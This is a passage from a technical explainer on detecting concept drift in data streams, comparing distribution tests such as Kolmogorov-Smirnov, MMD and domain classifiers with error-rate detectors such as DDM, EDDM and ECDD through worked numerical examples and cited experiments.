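The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is poor at detecting changes that affect few examples because, apart from sampling error, its statistic D can't exceed the share of examples affected. If 3% of payments become larger than any payment seen before, D is only about 0.03. With 500 examples per window, the test probably won't detect this change, but a test on the largest values would detect it immediately.

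### Large windows and harmless shifts

More data makes the test more sensitive, and eventually too sensitive to be useful. With 50,000 examples per window, the critical distance falls to about 0.0086. Suppose a temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. With 500 examples per window, the average has to move by about 1.1 degrees for the expected D to reach the critical distance. With 50,000, a tenth of a degree is enough, and a change that small would affect few models.

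In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found a shift between its training and test images, which supposedly come from the same distribution. They traced the shift to the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set and is more open and centred in the test set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the pixels of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. They also checked the classifier's accuracy and found the shift harmless.

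A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so a tiny p-value doesn't imply a large shift. An operator with large windows can set a minimum for D, say 0.05, and ignore smaller differences even if they are statistically significant. The right minimum depends on how the model uses the feature, which the test doesn't measure.

### Many features and many days

A model with 20 features needs 20 Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. If the features are independent and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that lowers it from 5% to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the features are correlated.

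The correction raises the critical distance slowly as the number of features grows, because α, like ADWIN's δ, appears inside a logarithm. With 500 examples per window, the critical distance rises from 0.086 to about 0.116 for 20 features and to 0.144 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. However, the payment shift with D = 0.10 would no longer trigger an alarm.

Testing every feature separately can produce many false alarms. The IKS detector runs an incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature and raises an alarm if any feature changes. In an experiment by Heyden and colleagues on streams with many features, about 4% of its alarms were correct, even at its best setting.

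False alarms also build up over time. A monitor that runs one independent test a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, since 1 − 0.95³⁰ is about 0.79. Dividing the 5% level by 30 keeps this chance below 5% for one month, but a stream has no fixed end. One solution is to run test number k at level 0.05/(k(k + 1)), because these levels add up to 0.05 over an unlimited number of tests. However, the monitor slowly becomes less sensitive, because each test needs a larger distance to raise an alarm. With 500 examples per window, the critical distance is 0.145 for the 30th test, where the level is about 0.00005, and 0.187 for the 1,000th.

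### Trees that count examples in cells

Testing one feature at a time also misses changes in how features vary together. Suppose a chemical plant's temperature and pressure are both high in 40% of readings and both low in another 40%. Each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. After a fault, the mixed combinations make up 40% each and the others 10% each. Temperature and pressure are each still high half the time. If neither has changed in any other way, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the two features cannot detect the change.

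Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, compare joint distributions by dividing the space of inputs into cells. Their kdq-tree cuts the range of one feature in half, then the next feature, and so on, and stops dividing a cell once it contains few examples. The detector counts the examples of each window in every cell and measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

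KL = Σ p_cur(cell) · ln( p_cur(cell) / p_ref(cell) )

In the plant, cutting each feature once gives four cells, and the divergence is 0.83. The detector sets its threshold with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the reference data and recording the divergence between them. With 500 readings per window and four cells, the divergence would exceed about 0.016 by chance only 5% of the time, so a value of 0.83 makes the fault obvious.

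A kdq-tree misses changes that only move examples within a cell. This is a serious problem when there are many features, because 500 examples allow only about nine rounds of halving before the average cell holds a single example. With 100 features, most are never cut, and a change in those features doesn't alter the cell counts unless it also affects the features that are cut. Heyden and colleagues cite experiments showing that the method doesn't suit high-dimensional data.

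Other methods also have trouble with many features. Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues call this problem "detectability loss" in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*. They study detectors that compare how likely the examples in each window are under a model of the old data. For independent, normally distributed features, the standard deviation of an example's log-likelihood grows with the square root of the number of features, so it is ten times larger with 100 features than with 1. If a drift shifts the average log-likelihood by the same amount, the detector needs about 100 times as many examples to find it with 100 features as with 1.

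### Principal components

A monitor can reduce the number of features before comparing the data. Principal component analysis replaces the original features with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much they vary, and the monitor can keep the first few. *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams* uses this approach in PCA-CD, a detector that projects the old and new windows onto the components, estimates each window's distribution along each component, and uses the largest divergence between the windows as its signal of change.

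The principal components that vary most are often the wrong ones to keep for detecting drift. Suppose temperature and pressure, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.98. The first component is essentially their sum and accounts for 99% of the variance, while the second is their difference. If a faulty gauge adds 0.5 to every pressure reading, the first component shifts by a quarter of its standard deviation and the second by 2.5 times its standard deviation. A monitor that keeps only the first component therefore discards the one that shows the fault more clearly. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (Tveten and Glad, 2019) presents a method that picks projections by their sensitivity to change. The method almost always selected some of the projections that vary least.

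PCA-CD can miss changes even when it keeps every component, because it examines them one at a time. *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes* (2015) points out that such methods treat the components as independent, so they may miss complex changes in correlations. Principal component analysis also needs a large window for stable estimates, which delays detection.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

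Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no cells or components. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. Rabanser and colleagues use k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average k within the old window) + (average k within the new window) − 2 · (average k between the windows)

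If the average similarity is 0.62 within the old window, 0.60 within the new one and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If both windows come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. A permutation test sets the threshold above which the result counts as evidence of drift.

With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions, including the fault that swaps the plant's combinations of temperature and pressure. With limited data, what the test detects depends heavily on the scale σ, which Rabanser and colleagues set to the median distance between examples. If typical readings are 20 degrees apart and a sensor starts rounding to whole degrees, the kernel values hardly change and the test will probably miss the rounding. With many features, most pairs of examples are about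 equally far apart, so a change in a few features has little effect on the averages.

The computation needed for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) grows with the square of the window size, because the test compares every pair of examples. Two windows of 1,000 examples contain about 2 million pairs, and two of 10,000 contain about 200 million. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran MMD on at most 1,000 new examples.

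### A classifier that separates old from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which window an example came from. If it does better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the windows must differ. Rabanser and colleagues call this a domain classifier. They trained it on half of each window and tested it on the other half, then used a binomial test to compare its accuracy with 50%. The classifier needs about 59% accuracy on 100 test examples, or about 53% on 1,000, to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level.

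In change B, the best possible classifier assigns every input below 0.5 to the old window and every input above it to the new one. It correctly classifies all the new inputs and half the old ones, so its accuracy is 75%.

The test misses any difference that the classifier can't learn. D3, a detector of this kind for streams, often uses logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. In the plant, the old readings cluster in two opposite corners and the new ones in the other two, so no straight line separates them well. A decision tree could separate them with two cuts, but more flexible classifiers generally need more data. The test also uses half of each window for training, which weakens the test when examples are scarce.

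The classifier can show which examples look least like the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues used this to trace the MNIST shift to the sixes.

### Embeddings of images and text

Individual pixels and words make poor features, so monitors for images and text usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an input. Rabanser and colleagues compared several representations on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated many kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class, and recorded how often each method detected them at the 5% significance level.

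| Method | 10 new examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, 32 principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD, embedding from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
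| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests used a Bonferroni correction and still did about as well as MMD. The best signal came from the outputs of a classifier trained on the original task, so this approach monitors the model rather than the data alone. Even the best methods missed many shifts, partly because some were tiny. With 10,000 examples, the best method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

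Every embedding discards information, so different inputs can have the same embedding. If a text encoder represents the topic of a loan application but ignores the amount, a test on its embeddings cannot detect that the amounts have doubled. The operator also has to use the same version of the encoder for both windows, because an update can change every embedding even if the texts haven't changed. Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and left language for future work.

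*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) trains the encoder on the stream itself. The detector divides the stream into short sub-windows, averages the embeddings in each, and raises an alarm when the distance between two neighbouring averages exceeds a threshold. That threshold is based on distances between samples in the same sub-window. Training pulls together the embeddings of samples from the same sub-window and pushes apart those from distant ones. The method did better than earlier detectors on a mix of artificial and real streams, but it assumes that distant sub-windows differ. If nothing has drifted, training still tries to separate them and might magnify chance differences. Slow drift is also hard to detect because the method compares only neighbouring sub-windows.

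### ABCD and reconstruction error

Heyden and colleagues' detector, ABCD, compresses each input to fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The compressor learns how features normally relate, so its reconstructions should get worse when those relations change. ABCD uses this model only to describe the inputs and needs neither labels nor the base learner, so it is still data-based monitoring.

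ABCD trains the compressor on 100 examples by default. For each later example, it computes the average squared difference between the original features and their reconstruction, and adds this loss to a growing window. Like ADWIN, it then looks for a split where the average loss differs between the older and newer parts. For a split with n₁ older and n₂ newer losses, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and a gap ε between the averages, Bernstein's inequality gives the bound

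p = 2 exp( −n₁(κε)² / (2(σ₁² + κMε/3)) ) + 2 exp( −n₂((1 − κ)ε)² / (2(σ₂² + (1 − κ)Mε/3)) )

where κ = n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and M is the furthest that a loss can lie from its expected value. ABCD tries up to 20 splits and reports a change if the smallest p is below 0.05. It then identifies the features whose reconstruction changed most, drops the older part of the window and trains a new compressor.

Suppose the average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.015, the standard deviation is 0.01, and each part contains 500 losses. With M = 0.1, p is about 0.0008 and ABCD raises an alarm. With M = 1, p is about 0.75 and it doesn't. For features scaled between 0 and 1, the theoretical limit is M = 1, but Heyden and colleagues found this far too cautious in practice and used 0.1. The bound then holds only if no loss differs from the mean by more than 0.1. ABCD also doesn't correct for trying many splits or for repeating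 the search at every example, whereas ADWIN corrects for the number of splits. ABCD's limit on false alarms is therefore looser than the nominal 5%, although Bernstein's inequality is conservative.

In experiments with a neural network as the compressor, 96% of ABCD's alarms were correct, and it detected 87% of the changes. Many of the test streams were classification data sorted by class, so a typical change was as drastic as a switch from one type of gas to another. Subtler drifts could be harder to detect.

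ABCD misses changes that leave the average reconstruction error the same. With principal components as the compressor, it caught only 65% of the changes, and Heyden and colleagues suspect that some changes ran along the components the compressor had kept. If temperature and pressure rise together in their usual proportion, a compressor that stores their sum can reconstruct them as well as before. Monitoring the first component would instead reveal the joint rise but could miss the faulty gauge.

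### Comparing labels at the same inputs

None of these tests on inputs can detect change A, where only the labels change. If labels are available, the same tests can be run on pairs (x, y), but they may reject simply because the inputs have shifted, as Zhu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*. To isolate real drift, a test has to compare p(y|x) between the windows while allowing p(x) to differ. Such a test is data-based, because it doesn't involve the deployed model, but like any error-rate detector, it can't run until labels arrive.

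Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that when inputs are continuous, no test can reliably detect a change in p(y|x), the rule relating inputs to labels, without further assumptions. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm whenever p(y|x) is unchanged, its chance of detecting any particular change is also at most 5%. This is because almost no two examples have exactly the same input. Suppose an old example with input 0.55 has label 1 and a new one with input 0.5500001 has label 0. The rule may have changed, or it may always have been so jagged that it gives these two inputs different labels. Only an assumption such as smoothness can rule out the second explanation.

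One practical method reweights the new examples so that their inputs match the old ones. In a milder version of change B, 90% of the new inputs lie above 0.5, compared with 50% of the old ones, and the rule stays the same. The share of label 1 rises from 50% to 90%. Weighting each new example above 0.5 by 0.5/0.9 and each one below by 0.5/0.1 brings the share back to 50%, so the test finds no real drift. In change A the inputs don't change, so every weight is 1 and the share of label 1 still falls from 50% to 40%. With 500 examples per window, that difference is about three standard errors.

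Lee and colleagues apply this idea to classifier tests and MMD. The weights have to be estimated, and bad estimates can look like drift. Large weights also reduce how much information the data provides. In the milder change B, 500 weighted new examples carry about as much information as 180 unweighted ones. The original change B has no new inputs below 0.5, so no weights could make the two sets match.

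Their other method treats the window an example came from as a third variable. If p(y|x) hasn't changed, the window provides no further information about y once x is known. Lee and colleagues show how to adapt the many existing tests for such conditional independence to two samples of fixed size.

Zhu and Zhao build a test by multiplying the errors of two regressions. One predicts from x which window an example came from, and the other predicts y from x using both windows together. In change A with equal windows, an input between 0.5 and 0.6 is equally likely to be old or new, and equally likely to have label 1 or 0. If the old window is coded as 1 and the new one as 0, both regressions predict 0.5 in that range. An old example's window code and label are both 0.5 above the predictions, and a new example's are both 0.5 below, so the product of the errors is 0.25 either way. Outside that range,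 the label is fully predictable, so the product is zero. In the milder change B, the product is zero everywhere. The actual test replaces y with a quantity from flow matching, a technique for generating data, so that it can also detect changes in the spread of y. It requires both regressions to become accurate quickly enough as the data grow.

Yu, Shaker and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions*, subtract the discrepancy between the inputs from the discrepancy between the pairs:

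D(y|x) = D(x, y) − D(x)

When the relation between x and y differed, their test detected it in at least 91% of runs with 500 examples per sample and three features. However, the input distribution was the same in both samples. The threshold comes from shuffling whole pairs (x, y) between the samples, which simulates the case where neither p(x) nor p(y|x) has changed. If only p(x) shifts, the shuffled samples no longer show how the test behaves without real drift, so the false alarm rate could differ from the intended one.

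### Tests that allow continuous checking

All these tests use a fixed amount of data, so false alarms again accumulate if the tests are run after every example. A test martingale avoids this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each example by a factor that averages 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so raising an alarm at 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

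Suppose each example yields an independent p-value and the monitor multiplies its capital by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and one of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 25, which is enough for an alarm. But when there is no drift, the capital usually shrinks, typically to less than a millionth of its starting value after 100 examples, and the monitor would then react very slowly to a drift. It therefore has to bet more cautiously or restart from time to time. With unlimited restarts, the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm no longer holds for the whole stream.

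*WATCH* (2025) builds martingales from weighted conformal p-values. An ordinary conformal p-value is the share of examples so far that are at least as strange as the newest one, by some chosen measure. The weighted version adjusts for an expected shift in p(x) by counting each example in proportion to how much more common its input has become. The monitor can therefore adapt to one shift and still detect others. An extreme p-value is evidence that p(y|x) has changed or that the weights are wrong, but doesn't show which.

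*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which also shows where the change is. It fits a curve for the expected y in each window, with a confidence band around it, and reports a difference at the inputs where the bands don't overlap. In change A, with enough data, those would be inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. Some of the bands hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check them after every example. Comparing expected values would miss a change in the spread of a numerical y, but the method can also compare whole distributions. For yes-or-no labels, comparing expected values is enough, because the expected label is the probability of a yes.

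## DDM and other detectors that track the error rate

The tests of p(y|x) in the previous section need labels but ignore the deployed model. An error-rate detector uses the same labels to score the model's predictions. This reduces each example to a single number, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and the detector has to decide whether errors have become more frequent. ADWIN can do this, but many error-rate detectors descend from a simpler method called DDM, short for Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced in 2004. Their argument runs as follows:

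1. While the concept is stable, errors are independent Bernoulli trials, like tosses of a biased coin.
2. While the concept is stable, a learner's error rate falls or levels off as it sees more examples.
3. A rise in the error rate that is too large to be chance therefore means that the concept has changed.

The claim about falling error rates comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. As Bayram and colleagues summarise it, the error rate depends on the number of examples and on the complexity of the models the learner can choose from. If the examples keep coming from one distribution, the error rate should fall as the learner sees more of them.

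### The warning and the alarm

Let p_i be the share of errors among the first i predictions. If errors are independent, its standard deviation is

s_i = √( p_i(1 − p_i)/i )

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i at the point where their sum was lowest. For each new example it takes these steps:

1. Update p_i and s_i, and replace the stored minimum if p_i + s_i is lower.
2. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples.
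3. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min, raise an alarm, train a new model on the examples since the warning, and start the statistics afresh.

If the sum drops back below the warning level before it reaches the drift level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Gama and colleagues equate the two levels with 95% and 99% confidence. But s_i also appears on the left of each inequality and is usually close to s_min, so the error rate has to rise by only about one standard deviation for a warning and two for an alarm. DDM also repeats the comparison after every example, each time against the lowest point so far, so the user can't infer from the nominal confidence levels how often to expect a false alarm.

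DDM's formulas don't work for a model that has made no mistakes so far. Both p_min and s_min are then zero, so a single mistake reaches the drift level, even if it comes from a wrong label.

### A jump from 10% to 30%

Suppose a model has made 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, so that p_min = 0.10 and s_min = 0.0095. The warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is about 0.128. If the error rate now jumps to 30%, the expected share of errors after k more examples is

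(100 + 0.3k) / (1,000 + k)

In expectation, the warning comes about 49 examples after the jump and the alarm about 104 after. The new model has roughly 55 examples to learn from, all from the new concept. DDM doesn't use the 49 examples between the jump and the warning, although they also follow the new concept.

After 10,000 stable examples, the alarm takes about 308 examples instead of 104. The longer history shrinks the standard deviation, which lowers the drift level to 0.109, but it also makes each new error move the average less, and this second effect is stronger. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the history's length, so alarms are slowest for models that have worked well for a long time.

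Slow drift makes this worse. If the error rate again stays at 10% for 10,000 examples and then climbs steadily to 30% over the next 10,000, the alarm comes about 2,840 examples into the climb. By then the current error rate is nearly 16%, while the average over the whole history is still below 11%.

RDDM, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, therefore discards old history. With the default settings in CapyMOA, it lets a concept grow to 40,000 examples and then recomputes its statistics from the latest 7,000. It also forces an alarm if a warning lasts for 1,400 examples. Its default warning and alarm levels are 1.773 and 2.258 standard deviations, instead of DDM's 2 and 3. In the worked case, DDM would need about 608 examples to raise an alarm after 40,000 stable ones, while RDDM, having just cut its history to 7,000, would need about 161. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data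 Streams* reports that RDDM's inventors found it more accurate than DDM, especially under gradual drift, despite more false positives.

### Errors that come in clusters

The assumption that errors are independent often fails. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, prove for two classes that errors are independent if the examples are, or if the model is equally likely to be wrong on either class. The only other exception is when the two classes' error rates happen to balance the strength of their clustering. Otherwise, dependence between successive labels carries over to the errors. For example, if a model misclassifies fraudulent payments more often than legitimate ones, and fraud comes in bursts, its mistakes come in bursts too.

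Žliobaitė and colleagues report that dependence between observations has little practical effect, especially when a test uses 50 or more observations. That must depend on how strong the dependence is. If predictions come in runs of ten that are all right or all wrong, 1,000 predictions contain only 100 independent outcomes. At an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is then 3 percentage points, but DDM's formula gives 0.95. A rise of about 2 points therefore triggers an alarm, even though chance alone often produces a rise that large.

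*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues more generally that any stream with drift has temporal dependence, because the time of an example carries information about its concept. A single instantaneous drift can leave the errors dependent for many examples afterwards. This matters more after DDM has missed a drift, when its history mixes two concepts, than for its first alarm, because the test only needs independence while nothing has changed.

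### When a rise in error is misleading

A learner's error can also rise while the concept is stable. A learner that keeps only a short window of examples stops improving once the window is full, and its accuracy then varies with the window's contents. A learner that overfits a few noisy examples can get worse on new ones. The PAC guarantee of falling error doesn't cover either case, so an alarm may be due to a problem with the learner rather than a change in the concept.

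Even when the world has changed, the drift may be virtual. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) tested eight types of model on datasets with controlled real and virtual drift. Virtual drift alone significantly lowered accuracy in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

In one of their examples, a model goes from always right to always wrong even though the labeling rule stays the same. Each input has two coordinates, and its label is positive if both have the same sign. At first, every input in the stream has a negative first coordinate, so a linear model can classify them all correctly by predicting positive when the second coordinate is negative. Then the stream switches to inputs whose first coordinate is positive, and the model gets every one wrong. A linear model has to relearn its boundary after the switch, whereas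 a decision tree could represent both halves at once.

Whether drift is real or virtual affects what should happen after an alarm. DDM trains the new model only on recent examples. In Hinder and colleagues' experiments, mixing old and new examples gave worse models than using new examples alone after real drift, but the difference was mostly inconclusive after virtual drift. Discarding the old data may therefore do more harm than good if the drift is virtual and only 55 new examples are available.

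The error can also rise when no better model exists. If the share of randomly wrong labels goes from 5% to 15%, the error of a perfect model rises by 10 percentage points. DDM then raises an alarm and replaces the perfect model with one trained on a few noisy examples.

### Drift that the error rate hides

The opposite failure is missing a drift because it doesn't raise the error rate. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that a concept can change without changing the error rate. For example, with its boundary at 0.55, the model from the first section is wrong on 5% of inputs while the true boundary is at 0.5. If the true boundary moves to 0.6, the model is wrong between 0.55 and 0.6 instead, which is again 5% of inputs.

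Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, dismiss such cases as very rare and unimportant, because performance doesn't suffer. But a retrained model could have brought the error down to zero. The error can even drop while the model becomes outdated. Suppose 15% of labels are wrong at first and the model is otherwise perfect. If the labelling then becomes reliable and the boundary moves as in change A, the error falls from 15% to 10%. DDM records a new minimum, although retraining could now remove every mistake.

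Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in the trained model's error coincides with a benefit from retraining if the lowest achievable error stays constant and the learner approaches it given enough data. If the lowest achievable error changes, the model's error can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would. Operators seldom know the lowest achievable error, so the condition is hard to check, but a known change in label quality is a good reason to distrust the alarm.

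### The 2004 experiments

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples per concept, using a perceptron (a simple linear model), a neural network and a decision tree. In SINE1 and SINE2, a curve separates the classes. SINIRREL1 and SINIRREL2 are the same datasets with two irrelevant features added. The labels reverse at each drift in these four datasets and in MIXED and GAUSS. In CIRCLES, the positive region is a circle that moves and grows, and STAGGER uses the same three concepts as the FLORA tests. The table gives the final model's error without and with DDM.

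| Dataset | Decision tree | Neural network | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 26.5% → 1.6% | 35.1% → 0.2% | 4.8% → 2.9% |
| SINE1 | 49.0% → 8.1% | 48.9% → 1.9% | 12.6% → 11.5% |
| SINIRREL1 | 48.3% → 8.8% | 47.9% → 6.8% | 15.9% → 13.9% |
| SINE2 | 47.7% → 10.0% | 49.2% → 11.8% | 27.1% → 26.2% |
| SINIRREL2 | 48.5% → 8.4% | 47.7% → 5.9% | 28.1% → 28.1% |
| MIXED | 49.1% → 46.5% | 24.0% → 6.5% | 10.0% → 11.1% |
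| GAUSS | 38.0% → 14.4% | 39.5% → 15.0% | 38.4% → 38.6% |
| CIRCLES | 20.5% → 10.9% | 23.3% → 22.5% | 41.0% → 41.3% |

The gains for the neural network and the decision tree were mostly large. Without detection, a tree that trains on equal numbers of examples with opposite labels can do little better than guess, which explains the many error rates near 49%. The perceptron gained little, and on three datasets its error rose slightly. Gama and colleagues conclude that DDM helps more with learners that can represent more complex concepts. The perceptron may also have gained little because it was already adapting by itself, since its error on SINE1 was only 12.6% without a detector.

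A complete reversal of the labels is about the easiest drift for an error-rate detector to find, because an accurate model suddenly becomes wrong almost all the time. The experiments also measured the error of the final model but not the detection delay or the number of false alarms.

The electricity data are more realistic. They cover 45,312 half-hour periods in New South Wales between May 1996 and December 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Gama and colleagues held back the last day or the last week for testing and used DDM to choose the training data for a decision tree. For comparison, they also trained on all the remaining data, on the last year, and on well over a hundred stretches of recent data, each a week shorter than the one before. They picked the best of these stretches by looking at the test labels, so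 it shows roughly what an ideal choice could achieve.

| Test period | All data | Last year | DDM's choice | Best stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 0.187 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Last week | 0.235 | 0.247 | 0.199 | 0.190 |

DDM chose the latest 3,836 examples for the one-day test and 3,548 for the one-week test. The one-day test is weak evidence because it has only 48 predictions, one for each half-hour. DDM made 5 mistakes (an error of 0.104) and the last-year rule made 6 (0.125). The one-week test is somewhat better evidence. DDM made 67 mistakes in 336 predictions, compared with 79 for a tree trained on everything.

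Later researchers used the same data as a running benchmark, which is even harder to interpret. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that repeating the last label gives an accuracy of 85.3%, because rises and falls come in long stretches. Naive Bayes with DDM reached 81.23% in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). Žliobaitė also considered a detector that raises alarms at random, attached to a model that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. The model's accuracy rose from 58% with no alarms to 85% with an alarm after every example.

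Finally, Gama and colleagues ran DDM with a decision tree on ADULT, a set of census records from a single point in time, so the concept should be stable. DDM never raised an alarm, which is reassuring, but one dataset isn't enough to establish a false alarm rate.

### EDDM and the distance between errors

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, measures the number of examples between one error and the next. The documentation of a software library, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, gives its aim as better detection of gradual drift without much loss on abrupt drift. EDDM tracks the mean distance p′ and its standard deviation s′, and stores their values at the point where p′ + 2s′ was highest. It then computes the ratio

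(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

and gives a warning when this falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90.

The mean distance is nearly the reciprocal of the overall error rate, so it adds little to what DDM already uses. EDDM differs from DDM mainly in its threshold, and also in using the spread of the distances. At an error rate of 10%, the mean distance is 10 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, which gives p′ + 2s′ ≈ 29. In the worked case, after 1,000 stable examples, EDDM raises its alarm about 107 examples after the jump, compared with 104 for DDM. After 10,000 stable examples, EDDM takes about 1,065 and DDM 308. EDDM's threshold ratio is fixed, so the short new distances must make up about a quarter of all recorded distances before it raises an alarm, however long the history is.

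Early in a stream, the same fixed ratio is too easy to reach. After 30 errors, the mean distance is typically off by 17%, so a fall of 10% is weak evidence of drift. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017) similarly observe in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* that EDDM may raise frequent alarms early in learning, which they attribute to the short distances between errors at that point. The same sensitivity may partly explain EDDM's reputation for catching gradual drift. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but warn that noise makes EDDM prone to false positives.

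### Recent results against the past

Several successors avoid DDM's dependence on history by evaluating recent predictions in a separate window. STEPD uses a test of equal proportions to compare accuracy over a short recent window with accuracy before it. Its usual significance levels are 0.05 for a warning and 0.003 for drift.

With a recent window of 30 predictions and 1,000 older ones at 10% error, nine recent errors are enough for an alarm. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the expected number of errors reaches nine once the window contains only new examples, so the alarm comes about 30 examples after the jump. A longer history hardly changes this. Before the jump, the chance of nine or more errors in the window at any given moment is about 0.2%, so false alarms become likely over a long stream. A rise from 10% to 15% would usually go unnoticed for much longer, because the expected number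 of errors would be only 4.5.

The test of equal proportions relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small counts. Khan and Sadaoui describe a variant, FPDD, that switches to Fisher's exact test when either window has fewer than five errors or fewer than five correct predictions. Another variant, WSTD, replaces the test of equal proportions with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The two tests are similar here because, when every value is 0 or 1, the ranks depend only on the number of errors in each window.

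HDDM replaces the normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies ADWIN. Pesaranghader and colleagues describe two versions. HDDM-A compares plain averages and suits abrupt drift, while HDDM-W gives recent results more weight and suits gradual drift.

Their own detector, FHDDM, is a simpler relative. It compares the accuracy in a sliding window of n predictions with the highest accuracy that any earlier window reached, and raises an alarm if the difference is at least

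ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 100 and δ = 0.002, ε is 0.176. If the best earlier window had the typical 10% error, a jump from 10% to 30% error triggers an alarm after about 88 examples. But the lowest error rate on record can only fall. Over 10,000 stable examples, some window of 100 may well contain only 2 errors, and 20 errors in a later window would then trigger an alarm. The bound covers a single comparison and doesn't account for choosing the best of many windows.

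### Control charts

Other detectors come directly from industrial quality control. The EWMA chart, short for exponentially weighted moving average, keeps an estimate Z of the current error rate. If X_t is the error indicator for the latest prediction, the update is

Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_(t−1) + λX_t

Ross and colleagues use λ = 0.2 in their version, ECDD, so that each result loses a fifth of its weight at every step. The baseline p̂ is the plain average of all errors so far. ECDD raises an alarm when

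Z_t > p̂ + L · √( p̂(1 − p̂) · λ/(2 − λ) )

where the full formula includes a correction that soon vanishes. A warning comes at half the limit L. After an alarm, the new model can start from the few examples since the warning.

ECDD's main advance is how it sets L. Ross and colleagues complain that most detectors give the user no control over false alarms. If a detector reports five changes in 500 examples, they may all be real, or the detector may give a false alarm every 100 examples. ECDD instead lets the user choose the average number of examples between false alarms. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find the value of L that achieves this average at each baseline error rate, and fitted a polynomial to the results for each choice of average. For a baseline of 10%, the polynomials give L = 2.15 for a false alarm every 100 examples and L = 3.36 for one every 400. The polynomial printed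 for 1,000 gives 1.91, which must be a misprint, since rarer false alarms require a higher limit.

With L = 3.36 and a baseline of 10%, the alarm threshold for Z is 0.44. If the error rate jumps to 30%, Z rises on average only to 0.30, so ECDD needs a cluster of errors to raise an alarm. Three in a row are always enough. The average wait for three in a row is about 1,110 examples at an error rate of 10% and about 51 at 30%. Other clusters can also trigger the alarm, so the actual waits are shorter. ECDD reacts quickly and doesn't slow down as the history grows, but its reliance on clusters makes it especially vulnerable to errors that come in runs.

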